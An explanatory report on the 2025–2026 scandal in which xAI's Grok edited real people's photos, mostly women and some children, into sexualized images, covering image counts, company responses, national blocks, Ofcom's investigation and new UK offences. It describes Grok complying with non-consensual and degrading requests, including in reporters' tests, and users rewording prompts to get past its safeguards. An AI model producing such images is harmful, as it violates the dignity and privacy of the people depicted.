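# The Grok sexualized image-editing scandal and how regulators responded, 2025–2026

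## What Grok did and how many images it made

Grok is a chatbot and image generator that Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, released in November 2023. From late December 2025, users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, had Grok edit photographs of real people without their permission to show them nearly naked or in sexual poses. Most of the people were women, and some were children. Grok posted the edited images publicly.

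Altering someone's photo with AI in this way is usually called nudification. A non-consensual intimate image is a real or AI-made sexual or intimate image of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a legal category of sexual images of children. Many countries include AI-made images in it, but not every sexualized image of a child meets the legal definition. Within weeks of the first reports, several countries had blocked Grok or opened investigations, and plaintiffs were still filing new lawsuits against Musk's companies in November 2026.

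### Ownership and the three ways of reaching Grok

X Corp. runs the social network X, and xAI develops Grok. The two became sister companies under one holding company on 28 March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the parent of that holding company on 2 February 2026 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). xAI has since taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Rankin (*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, 2026).

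Users could have Grok edit a picture in three main ways. Grok has its own account on X, which xAI operates, and anyone who mentions that account in a reply gets an answer in the same thread, public by default. From 23–24 December 2025 there was also an "Edit image" button on pictures in X, including other people's pictures. It sent the user to Grok's own website, where Grok made the edit, and the user could then download the result or post it on X. Finally, xAI offers Grok as a separate app and website, where others see the output only if the user shares a link. (X has a private Grok chat window too, and its output stays out of view in the same way.)

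The route matters because the later restrictions and the laws both treated some routes differently from others. X's first limits, in January 2026, did not apply to Grok's app and website. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, notes that the act covered X but did not at that time cover Grok's website and apps. The button is hard to classify because it was on X but used a separate site to do the work.

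### How an edit came about

A typical case began with an ordinary photo a woman had posted of herself. A stranger replied, tagged Grok and asked in a few words for different clothing. Grok altered the photo without asking her and posted the result under the original, where her followers could see it. X Corp. and xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people shown, and that users bore primary responsibility for what they generated.

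People on X usually used Grok by replying to other people's posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account and found that 95.3 percent were replies. In 97.5 percent of those, the user was replying to someone else's post. These figures cover every use of the account, including plain questions, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images.

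xAI's explanation to the Canadian regulator was that "adversarial users" had got round its safeguards with innocuous-looking words. Some no doubt did. But AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, and the requests that reporters published at the time were blunt ones. Evasion can therefore account for only part of what happened.

Nudification tools had existed for years. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) described them as largely confined to niche websites and Telegram channels, and usually requiring some effort or payment. Grok's version needed no technical skill and was free until X put it behind a subscription in January. It also posted the picture in the thread where the victim was already talking to people she knew, whereas users of the older tools had to distribute it themselves.

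### From image generation to the surge

Grok gained image generation in August 2024 through Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs. Fortune (2024) attributed much of the feature's appeal to a deliberate lack of substantial guardrails. xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, that December. The change that mattered most for the later scandal came in spring 2025, when xAI let Grok's account on X generate images in March and edit them about a month later.

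The first reports of undressing came within weeks. On 6 May 2025, Maiberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* that users were replying to women's photos with requests to undress them and getting back pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had spotted the practice. Grok then began refusing these requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. But the behaviour continued, and in June a post on X about it drew more than 27 million views.

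In July 2025 xAI released a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face in an edited picture. This also makes the victim of a nudified image easier to recognise. The separate app soon had a video setting named "Spicy". eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* reported that it could produce realistic sexual content without an explicit request. In August civil society groups wrote to warn of a flood of non-consensual deepfakes. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, one of the signatories, later told Reuters that the groups had called xAI's image generator "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

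The "Edit image" button followed just before Christmas. xAI says that it learned of the sexual images on 28 December and began to investigate that day. Grok's account also posted an apology for an image, made on the 28th, of two girls whose ages it gave as 12 to 16. Many people read the apology as an admission by the company, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) showed that a user had prompted Grok to write it. The date xAI gave is better evidence of when the company knew about the problem, and it is three days before the number of images jumped.

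The number of images Grok posted jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The hourly rate rose from about 1,400 to about 20,000. Musk's post probably accelerated an existing trend, since AI Forensics saw requests to undress people escalate throughout December.

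### The counts

Several groups tried to measure how much of this output was sexual, and their figures are easy to confuse.

Bouchaud collected about 20,000 images that Grok's account posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content, and used a Google model to classify them. Fifty-three percent showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Two percent of the images, about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. A manual check of those 400 found 30 images of young or very young girls and women in minimal attire. The study did not estimate totals beyond this sample.

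Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people into bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so Reuters may have missed some results.

The researcher Genevieve Oh looked at everything Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5–6 January and found about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour combined, according to TechSpot.

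For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues analyzed 525,000 images from 1–7 January, using one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual. They also checked a selection by eye. They estimated that sexualized images of women made up at least 41 percent of Grok's images, which comes to at least 1.8 million over the nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, 101 of them probably of children, according to CCDH's table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, those counts give estimates of 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 of children. CCDH counted an image as sexualized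 if it was a photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or if it was more explicit.

Converted to a common rate, the four counts that allow it look like this:

| Count | Period | What it covers | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 10 minutes, 2 January | Bikini edits made in full or in part | about 170 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | about 6,700 |
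| Conger and colleagues | 9 days, 31 December–8 January | Sexualized images of women | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days, 29 December–8 January | Sexualized images of men, women and children | about 11,400 |

The count in the first row is low because it covers one kind of request over ten minutes, and only what reporters could see. It is more useful as a rough measure of how often Grok complied (28 of 102 requests) than of how many images it made.

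The gap between the last two rows comes mainly from what each group counted as sexualized, and the different dates matter little. Applying the Times's 41 percent to CCDH's 4.6 million images gives 1.9 million, hardly more than the Times's own total. CCDH included men, who might account for a fifth of its figure if its sample resembled Bouchaud's. Without them, CCDH's share would still be about 53 percent, and the most likely reason for the remaining gap is that CCDH counted all swimwear while the Times set out to be conservative. Oh's lower figure may also reflect a narrower category, although it covers a single day, which need not match an average over nine or eleven days.

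None of these is a count of illegal images. CCDH did not look at the requests behind the pictures, so, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted, its total mixes edits of real people's photos with pictures that Grok made from text alone. A picture of an invented adult in a swimsuit has no victim whose consent is at issue. The 23,000 images of children include any child in swimwear, so many would fall outside the legal definition of CSAM, although some commentators have applied the term to all of them. That figure is also based on only 101 images, which gives it a sampling range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

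There is firmer evidence that some of Grok's output was criminal, but no total for the criminal images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported that its analysts had found images of girls aged 11 to 13, apparently made with Grok Imagine, that would be child sexual abuse material under British law. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making them.

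Those images point to the separate app and website, which all the counts above leave out. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* reported on a cache of about 1,200 links to Grok Imagine output, around 800 of which still held images or videos. Bouchaud reviewed them for AI Forensics. The material dated back to August 2025 and was far more explicit than anything in the public replies, with full nudity, sexual acts and sometimes violence. Nearly a tenth showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. The cache consisted of links that users had shared or that had appeared in search results, so these proportions can't be generalized to the app's output as a whole. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made there.

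### Safeguards before the surge

Grok had limits before December. Newcombe reported that in May 2025 it refused requests for complete nudity and produced images with lingerie or a bikini instead. This kind of limit covers how much an image shows but not whether the person in the photo agreed, so a bikini edit of a stranger could be allowed.

In the lawsuit Rankin describes, Virginia's attorney general alleges that Grok's published system prompt (the standing instructions that guide the model) included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. The company replied that it tightened its protections promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

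The Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the fullest account of xAI's internal controls, drawing on former employees and documents. According to two people, xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That team worked on preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. The figure doesn't include everyone at xAI who worked on preventing abuse, though it is often read that way. Much of the remaining responsibility lay with a small group of senior staff in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced their departures in early December, shortly before the button appeared.

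According to the same investigation, X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and they had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. Their main defence against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was to match uploads against a database of known illegal images, which could not catch new images made by Grok because they were not in the database.

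xAI had meanwhile relaxed its approach to sexual content. It had at first told staff who reviewed training material to skip such content so that Grok would not learn to make it, but by summer 2025 one worker on the image generator heard that labelling AI nudes was fine. This person estimated that Grok had complied with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone since the spring. That is one person's recollection, and it is far above the rate that Reuters saw in January. The true figure probably varied a good deal from month to month and from route to route.

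### The people in the pictures

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself with her cat and found strangers asking Grok to undress her. She assumed Grok would not comply, but the pictures appeared, and when she objected on X, copycats asked for more explicit ones. She told Reuters she felt shame "for a body that is not even mine". Cress's *Woman felt 'dehumanised' after Musk's Grok AI used to digitally remove her clothes* quotes Samantha Smith, who told the BBC she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype". Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* reports that Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, said Grok had sexualized photos of her at 14. St. Clair later sued.

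Staying off X does not protect people, because others can post pictures of them there, as the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS. CCDH found that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Engadget reported that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

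## What Musk and xAI said, what they restricted, and the countries that blocked Grok

Musk first treated the images as a joke. Masnick and Bode recount in *grok*, a page of posts from the blog Techdirt, that he answered "perfect" when Grok put his head on a bikini picture. On 2 January he posted laughing emojis at a toaster in a bikini, while xAI sent reporters the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". Once reports about children spread, he and his companies began to defend themselves.

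### The defences

X's main defence was that users were to blame. By 5 January the company was warning that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Crowell & Moring's law firm briefing *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* describes this as X's initial response. A reasonable argument for this position is that the user picks the victim, writes the request, and is better placed than Grok to know whether the person in the photo agreed.

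xAI later produced figures to show that it acted on the threat. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, for allegedly making CSAM with Grok. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) called the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user over explicit material. In the complaint, which Masnick and Bode quote, xAI put its enforcement in 2026 at 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It counted at least 244 resulting arrests.

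Some users did face consequences, but reports to the National Center concern children, and most of the people in Grok's edits were adult women. Many of those edits were not clearly illegal where users made them, so a threat limited to illegal content did not cover them. By July, xAI's terms banned "undressing or nudifying real persons" even where the law did not.

New plaintiffs in a class action accuse xAI of failing to give police enough information about an alleged perpetrator (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Masnick and Bode, the plaintiffs claim that xAI reported the case but sent only the original photo, and did not respond when investigators asked for the Grok images and the IP address. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, xAI was slow to help catch the kind of user it blames. xAI may still be liable even if the user is guilty.

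On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and added, "Literally zero." He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests, and seemed to blame the sexualized images on "adversarial hacking", according to AJ Bell's *UK welcomes new Grok restrictions after outcry over deepfakes*. Read narrowly, his statement about underage images could be true, because it covers only nudity and only what he knew, whereas CCDH's estimate for children also counted swimwear.

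As a description of what Grok had made, it does not stand up. The week before, the Internet Watch Foundation had reported the criminal images of young girls, and WIRED had described the cache of explicit Grok Imagine links. In July xAI itself alleged in court that a user had "manipulated Grok to create CSAM". That user may have acted after 14 January, but the allegation is hard to square with the claim that Grok refuses illegal requests. (Grok's account had also posted about "lapses in safeguards", as DW reported in early January, but like the chatbot's apology that was not a company statement.)

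Musk's quarrel with the British government began on 9 January, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer said he wanted all options on the table, which people took to include a ban on X. Musk replied the next day that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship". He also called it "fascist" and later posted a picture of Starmer in a bikini. GB News' *Elon Musk's X under investigation over AI sexual image generation tool* repeated the "fascist" charge.

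The censorship argument has some force against a ban on all of X. A ban would cut off millions of lawful posts because of a fault in one feature, and a government that disliked what people wrote there might welcome that. British law limits this risk by requiring the communications regulator, Ofcom, to ask a court for a blocking order, which the court could grant only if it was proportionate to preventing significant harm, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains.

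The argument that governments wanted a pretext for silencing X fits their actions much less well. Britain did not block X, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked only Grok. When X announced limits on image editing, Ofcom continued the investigation it had opened two days earlier but welcomed the change, which a government seeking a pretext would have had little reason to do.

Grok's defenders also objected that other tools could do the same. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), from a British society for technology lawyers, mentions a report in The Times that ChatGPT could also digitally undress women. But when Reuters reporters tried identical or nearly identical requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama in January, all three declined every time. A more determined user might have got further, but the three tools handled plain requests differently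 from Grok. ChatGPT also does not post its pictures under the victim's own photo.

### The January restrictions

X's first restriction, on 9 January, limited image replies from Grok's account to paying subscribers. TechSpot (2026) showed that free users could no longer get an edit by tagging Grok in a public reply, but could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or in the X app by pressing and holding an image. The separate Grok app had not changed. Subscribers could still use every route.

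Payment ties an account to a card, which may have deterred some people. But X was now charging for the function that victims had complained about, and Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called this "monetizing abuse".

On 14 January, X announced more serious restrictions. Its safety team said "technological measures" would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and The Washington Times (2026) quoted the team as saying this applied to all users, "including paid subscribers". X also said that in countries where such images are illegal, it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes. This block covered Grok's account and the Grok chat inside X.

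Accounts of the announcement differ on where the editing ban applied. Crowell & Moring describe it as limited to places where the images are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it applied everywhere and that only the ban on generating images depended on local law. X's wording fits DeepLearning.AI's version better, because the sentence about editing contains no geographical limit. However, IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) notes that X had not indicated that the change would be uniform worldwide.

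The announced rules did not restrict Grok's standalone app or website. On the evening of the announcement, reporters at The Verge (2026) used a free account in the Grok app to make revealing images of a person. *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*, a WIRED story, reported that the website still seemed able to produce such images. Meanwhile, Musk invited people on X to try to break Grok's image moderation.

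The gap in the restrictions roughly matched a gap in the law. Ofcom said in February that Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes online services assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, does not cover some chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot. X had therefore tightened the routes that most exposed it to regulators. It may have done so for legal reasons, or it may have dealt with the most visible problem first.

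### Whether the January limits worked

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, ran the most systematic test. The Irish Examiner published their account as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented scenarios in which the person pictured had not consented, and in many cases also told Grok that the person was vulnerable or that the image was meant to degrade them.

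Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts from reporters. For 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and for 17 they had told it the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January they tried 43 more prompts and got sexualized images from 29. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance.

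Because the reporters devised the prompts, these rates don't show how often Grok complied with ordinary users. Musk's "adversarial hacking" cannot explain the results, since the reporters disguised nothing and told Grok that the person had not agreed. Grok also did not clearly refuse every time it failed to produce a sexualized image of the person. It called the request inappropriate in only seven of those 24 cases. In other cases it did not respond, returned a generic error or showed a different, apparently invented person.

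The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which laws such as the US Take It Down Act might cover. They also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many images. The January limits therefore reduced the public posting that had made Grok unusual, but the chatbot still made similar pictures in private.

CBS journalists tested the tool on 26 January. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reported that it still worked in the standalone app and for verified X users in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The result for the app was to be expected, since the new rules X had announced did not cover it. The result for verified users is more damaging, because X had said the limits would apply to paying users too. It shows that the limits could fail on X itself, but not how often they did.

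Engadget reported in *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) that Grok would still undress men despite the new safeguards. It also reported that the safeguards stopped some of the more obvious requests, but that users could get round them by rewording.

### From March to October

By 19 March xAI had restricted Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on both the standalone website and the app, closing the free route that The Verge's reporters had used two months earlier. Like the limit of 9 January, this narrowed access to the tool without restricting what subscribers could make with it.

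Images also continued to reach X. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported that a review found dozens of AI-generated sexualized images of real women posted there within a month, despite X's promise. NBC reported only the images its journalists found, so its figure can't be compared with the much larger total that Conger and colleagues estimated for the surge.

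In June, WIRED examined the standalone site again. *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found that dozens led to sexualized images and videos, some made without the consent of the person shown. Users had recently shared some of the links on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI then removed the links.

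WIRED's review shows that xAI had left such material on its own site, where others could find it. The review cannot establish how readily Grok would have made new images in June, because the posts carried no creation dates and some of the images could have been older than the January limits. The true amount could be much larger than the review found, because Grok Imagine does not appear to make its output public by default.

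On 14 October, Ofcom disclosed two further changes, which press reports tended to conflate. X had closed a gap in its age checks that sometimes let accounts that had not proved their age see pornography. Ofcom said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to its investigation. The other change blocked users with British IP addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content in the Grok app, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*.

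The new block finally covered the standalone app, but only for users in Britain. It also applied only to pornography, and a bikini edit of a stranger might not count as pornographic. Punto Informatico said users could get around the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. That is a reasonable inference about any block based on IP addresses, but the publication did not report testing it.

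The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also repeated in October an undated finding, attributed to Reuters, that Grok still made sexualized images when told the subjects had not consented. The finding matches the January test and should not be taken as a test of the October changes. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, records that Ofcom announced its own audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices under its control. Ofcom's October update gave no results from that audit.

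### Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok without waiting for an investigation to finish. All three later restored access, two of them after the companies had announced or promised changes. A company loses users and attention from the first day of a block, whereas a fine may take years to impose or never come.

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and cited its strict anti-pornography laws. Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises the country's digital space, said that manipulating and sharing people's photos without consent could violate their privacy and image rights. Officials' initial findings were that Grok lacked effective controls against explicit deepfakes of Indonesian residents, according to Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*. Indonesia restored access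 on 1 February.

Malaysia followed with its own block on 11 January. Its communications regulator cited "repeated misuse" of Grok to make obscene and non-consensual images, including some of women and children, and said Grok would stay blocked until X Corp. and xAI had strong enough safeguards. It lifted the block on 23 January, after X announced additional safety measures.

The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January under its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. It reversed the decision five days later, when xAI promised to remove specific tools because of concerns about child safety.

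It is hard to judge how much the blocks achieved. X announced its main restrictions on 14 January, four days after Indonesia acted, but by then Britain had opened an investigation and Starmer had raised the possibility of a ban. California's attorney general also announced an investigation that day. Any of these could have influenced the company. The Philippine case is better evidence that a block works as leverage, because it began after X had announced its new limits and ended with a further promise.

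Japan's government summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and asked for improvements. The next step under the country's AI law, which has no penalties, was non-binding advice. A week after the summons, the minister responsible said X had not yet replied.

The blocks were much weaker as a way of protecting victims. A VPN can usually get round a national block, and users abroad could still have Grok edit a photo of a woman in Jakarta. Because the three governments blocked Grok but not X, people in their countries could also still see the pictures that users elsewhere had Grok post.

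It is also unclear how well anyone checked whether the companies kept their promises. CBS and Reuters found in late January that Grok was still undressing people in images, after Malaysia had already restored access. But the journalists were in the United States and Europe, and X varied some of its limits by country, so their results cannot show whether Malaysians, Filipinos or Indonesians got the protection their governments had negotiated.

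### The campaign to remove the apps

Campaigners and politicians in the United States tried to get Apple and Google to apply similar pressure. Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote open letters asking the two chief executives to remove X's app from their stores, arguing that making non-consensual sexual images broke the stores' terms. On 15 January a campaign called Get Grok Gone delivered letters demanding the removal of Grok. It said xAI's restrictions were not enough and accused Apple and Google of profiting from the abuse.

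The campaign to get Apple and Google to remove the apps failed. Removal could have stopped new downloads worldwide of the Grok app, which X's January limits had not covered. It would not have closed Grok's website or deleted the app from phones that already had it.

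## British and EU investigations, and Britain's new offences

Apple and Google were free to leave the apps in their stores, but platform laws in Britain and the EU require X to look for risks of illegal content and reduce them. Both jurisdictions opened cases in January 2026. Enforcement under these laws is slow, though, and a gap in Britain's law left much of Grok uncovered.

### Ofcom's case against X

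Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish subsidiary that provides the service.

Ofcom begins an Online Safety Act case by gathering evidence, and it can send legally binding requests for information. It sent the first ones to X within about a week of opening the case. If the evidence gives Ofcom reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the law, it issues a provisional notice explaining why. The company can reply in full before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom can then order specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

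Ofcom judges whether X took appropriate steps, and does not have to rule on each picture. When it opened the case, it listed the duties it would examine. X had to assess the risk of people in Britain seeing illegal content, and update that assessment before any significant change to the service. It also had to take steps to prevent users from seeing "priority" illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and CSAM, and to remove illegal content quickly once it knew of it. Other duties concerned users' privacy and children's access to pornography.

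The duty to update the risk assessment may be the easiest to enforce. The rules on illegal content took effect in mid-March 2025, before Grok's account could edit images and before the "Edit image" button appeared. If either feature was a significant change, X had to make a new assessment before introducing it. Failing to do so would be a breach regardless of how many of the images were illegal, so a regulator could prove it without a reliable count, which nobody has.

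On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case because X had closed the gap in its age checks. It stopped examining X's duties to carry out children's risk assessments, protect children from harmful content and handle complaints about such content. It made no findings on these duties and may return to them. The case still covers illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints about it.

Ofcom's narrowed case still covers the sexualized images of children. Ofcom set aside duties concerning what children might see on X, but CSAM falls under the duties on illegal content, which remain.

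Ofcom said that it was still gathering evidence and considering whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. The News International made a decision sound closer, reporting that the investigation had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. On 2 December, almost eleven months after the investigation began, it was still open and Ofcom had announced no provisional notice.

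Some of this delay is procedural. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that such investigations typically take months and that a fair process was essential for its decisions to stand. A company with X's resources would probably challenge a weak decision in court. However, the process offers little help to people whose images are circulating while an investigation is under way.

### Why Ofcom did not simply block X

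At Ofcom's request, a court could block X or make payment providers or advertisers withdraw from it. According to the February update, the law sets a high bar for blocking, and Ofcom was unlikely to seek it routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

Another obstacle is that Ofcom can begin the court process for blocking a service only while the service is still in breach, as its head of online safety told a House of Lords committee in October (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). If X's changes had brought it back within the law, Ofcom could still fine it for the earlier failure but could not have it blocked. A company that breaks the rules during a surge and then fixes the problem is therefore unlikely to face a blocking order.

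Interim orders exist for urgent cases, but Griffiths said they require about as much evidence as a full order. He suggested that Parliament lower that threshold and also consider letting Ofcom itself order a service to take urgent temporary action. That power might have let Ofcom make X suspend image editing in the first week of January. Letting a regulator act without a court's prior approval poses a risk to lawful speech, and Griffiths accepted that the power would need limits and safeguards.

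### The gap for chatbots

Ofcom investigated X but not xAI, because of how the Online Safety Act defines the services it covers. Broadly, these are services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. The act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

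Even when the act covers a chatbot, it regulates only some of what the chatbot produces. Images the chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally regulated only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. If they are pornographic, the service must keep children from seeing them.

The act's rules on illegal content applied when Grok's account posted an edited picture in a thread on X, because X is a service for sharing content. Those rules generally did not cover the same picture if someone made it alone in the Grok app. xAI might have had to check the user's age if the picture was pornographic, but a bikini edit might not have triggered even that requirement. An age check also would not protect the woman in the photo, since an adult who passed it could still make the image.

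Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but it was still demanding answers from xAI and considering an investigation into whether the company complied with the rules on age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert overstated Ofcom's position by summarizing it as a decision that xAI was outside its jurisdiction.

### The offence of creating or requesting an image

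When the surge began, sharing a non-consensual intimate image, including one made with AI, was already a crime in Britain, but creating one of an adult was not. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, included offences of creating such an image and of asking for one, but ministers had not brought them into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) records that critics accused the government of acting too slowly, and that the Grok controversy prompted it to act. The offences took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

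The delay mattered because the sharing offence might not cover a user who asked for a picture that Grok's account then posted. The request offence covers that user, because a person commits it by asking, even if no image results. On X, the request was usually a public reply under the user's own account name.

According to Holder, a solicitor at the firm Kangs, an image counts only if it appears to be a photograph or film of a real adult and appears to show that person "in an intimate state". The last condition could be disputed for many of Grok's edits, because a court may have to decide whether a particular bikini picture meets it. The two offences do not apply to images of children, but existing law already covered AI-made sexual images of them.

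The government also decided to make both offences "priority" offences under the Online Safety Act. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, provides for this. Platforms then have to try to stop people from encountering such images, as well as remove them. The Crime and Policing Act also gives services 48 hours to take down an intimate image after a valid report. The deadline is clear, but two days is a long time for a picture to stay under the victim's own post. The duty to prevent such images would do more than the removal deadline against a tool as fast as Grok.

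Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) reports that that act also makes it a crime to fail to comply with requirements on intimate images in a final Ofcom decision. Ministers told the House of Commons that senior executives could be personally liable. None of this can affect X until Ofcom reaches a final decision against it.

### The ban on nudification tools

Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 applies to companies that supply the tools, which the new offences for users do not cover. Since 29 June it has been an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing, which can be a program or an online service, "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors and managers who consented to or connived in the offence are also guilty.

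The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make intimate images of someone without consent.

The test is easy to apply to a website that advertises that it undresses women, but much harder to apply to Grok, because Grok also answers questions, writes code and draws landscapes. The government described the offence broadly at first. Hanson and Levitt (2026) said in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it would capture "all intimate image generators (apps, websites, AI models, bots and more)", whether or not the people shown had consented. That description leaves open what counts as an intimate image generator.

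By April ministers were treating Grok separately from nudification tools. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that the offence would criminalise the developers who make and supply those tools. She said that a separate power to extend the Online Safety Act would make "general-purpose AI chatbots, such as Grok" remove illegal images. The government therefore seems not to have expected to rely mainly on the criminal offence to deal with Grok.

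Section 99 does not expressly require that making intimate images be the tool's only or main purpose, and "all the circumstances" could include how a company marketed a feature and what it did after warnings. A prosecutor could point to Grok Imagine's "Spicy" setting and the months of complaints. xAI would answer that it supplies a general image generator, that its terms forbid nudification, and that it has added safeguards. The outcome would probably depend on whether those measures amount to all reasonable steps. On a plain reading, section 99 could cover a general-purpose tool if its maker knowingly leaves it able to make such images, but not merely because some people misuse it.

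A prosecution over the surge itself is unlikely for two reasons. The offence was not in force in January, so images from that month could serve only as background to a case about later conduct. It also applies only in England and Wales, and it covers acts committed abroad only by British nationals and bodies formed under British law. A case against xAI, an American company, would therefore probably have to rest on its supplying Grok to people in England and Wales.

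A separate provision covers tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images and, unlike section 99, also makes it a crime to possess one. *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, the official text, still listed the provision as not yet in force in July. Osborne Clarke says it is aimed partly at AI models that people have tuned to produce such images. That description again fits a specialised tool better than it fits Grok.

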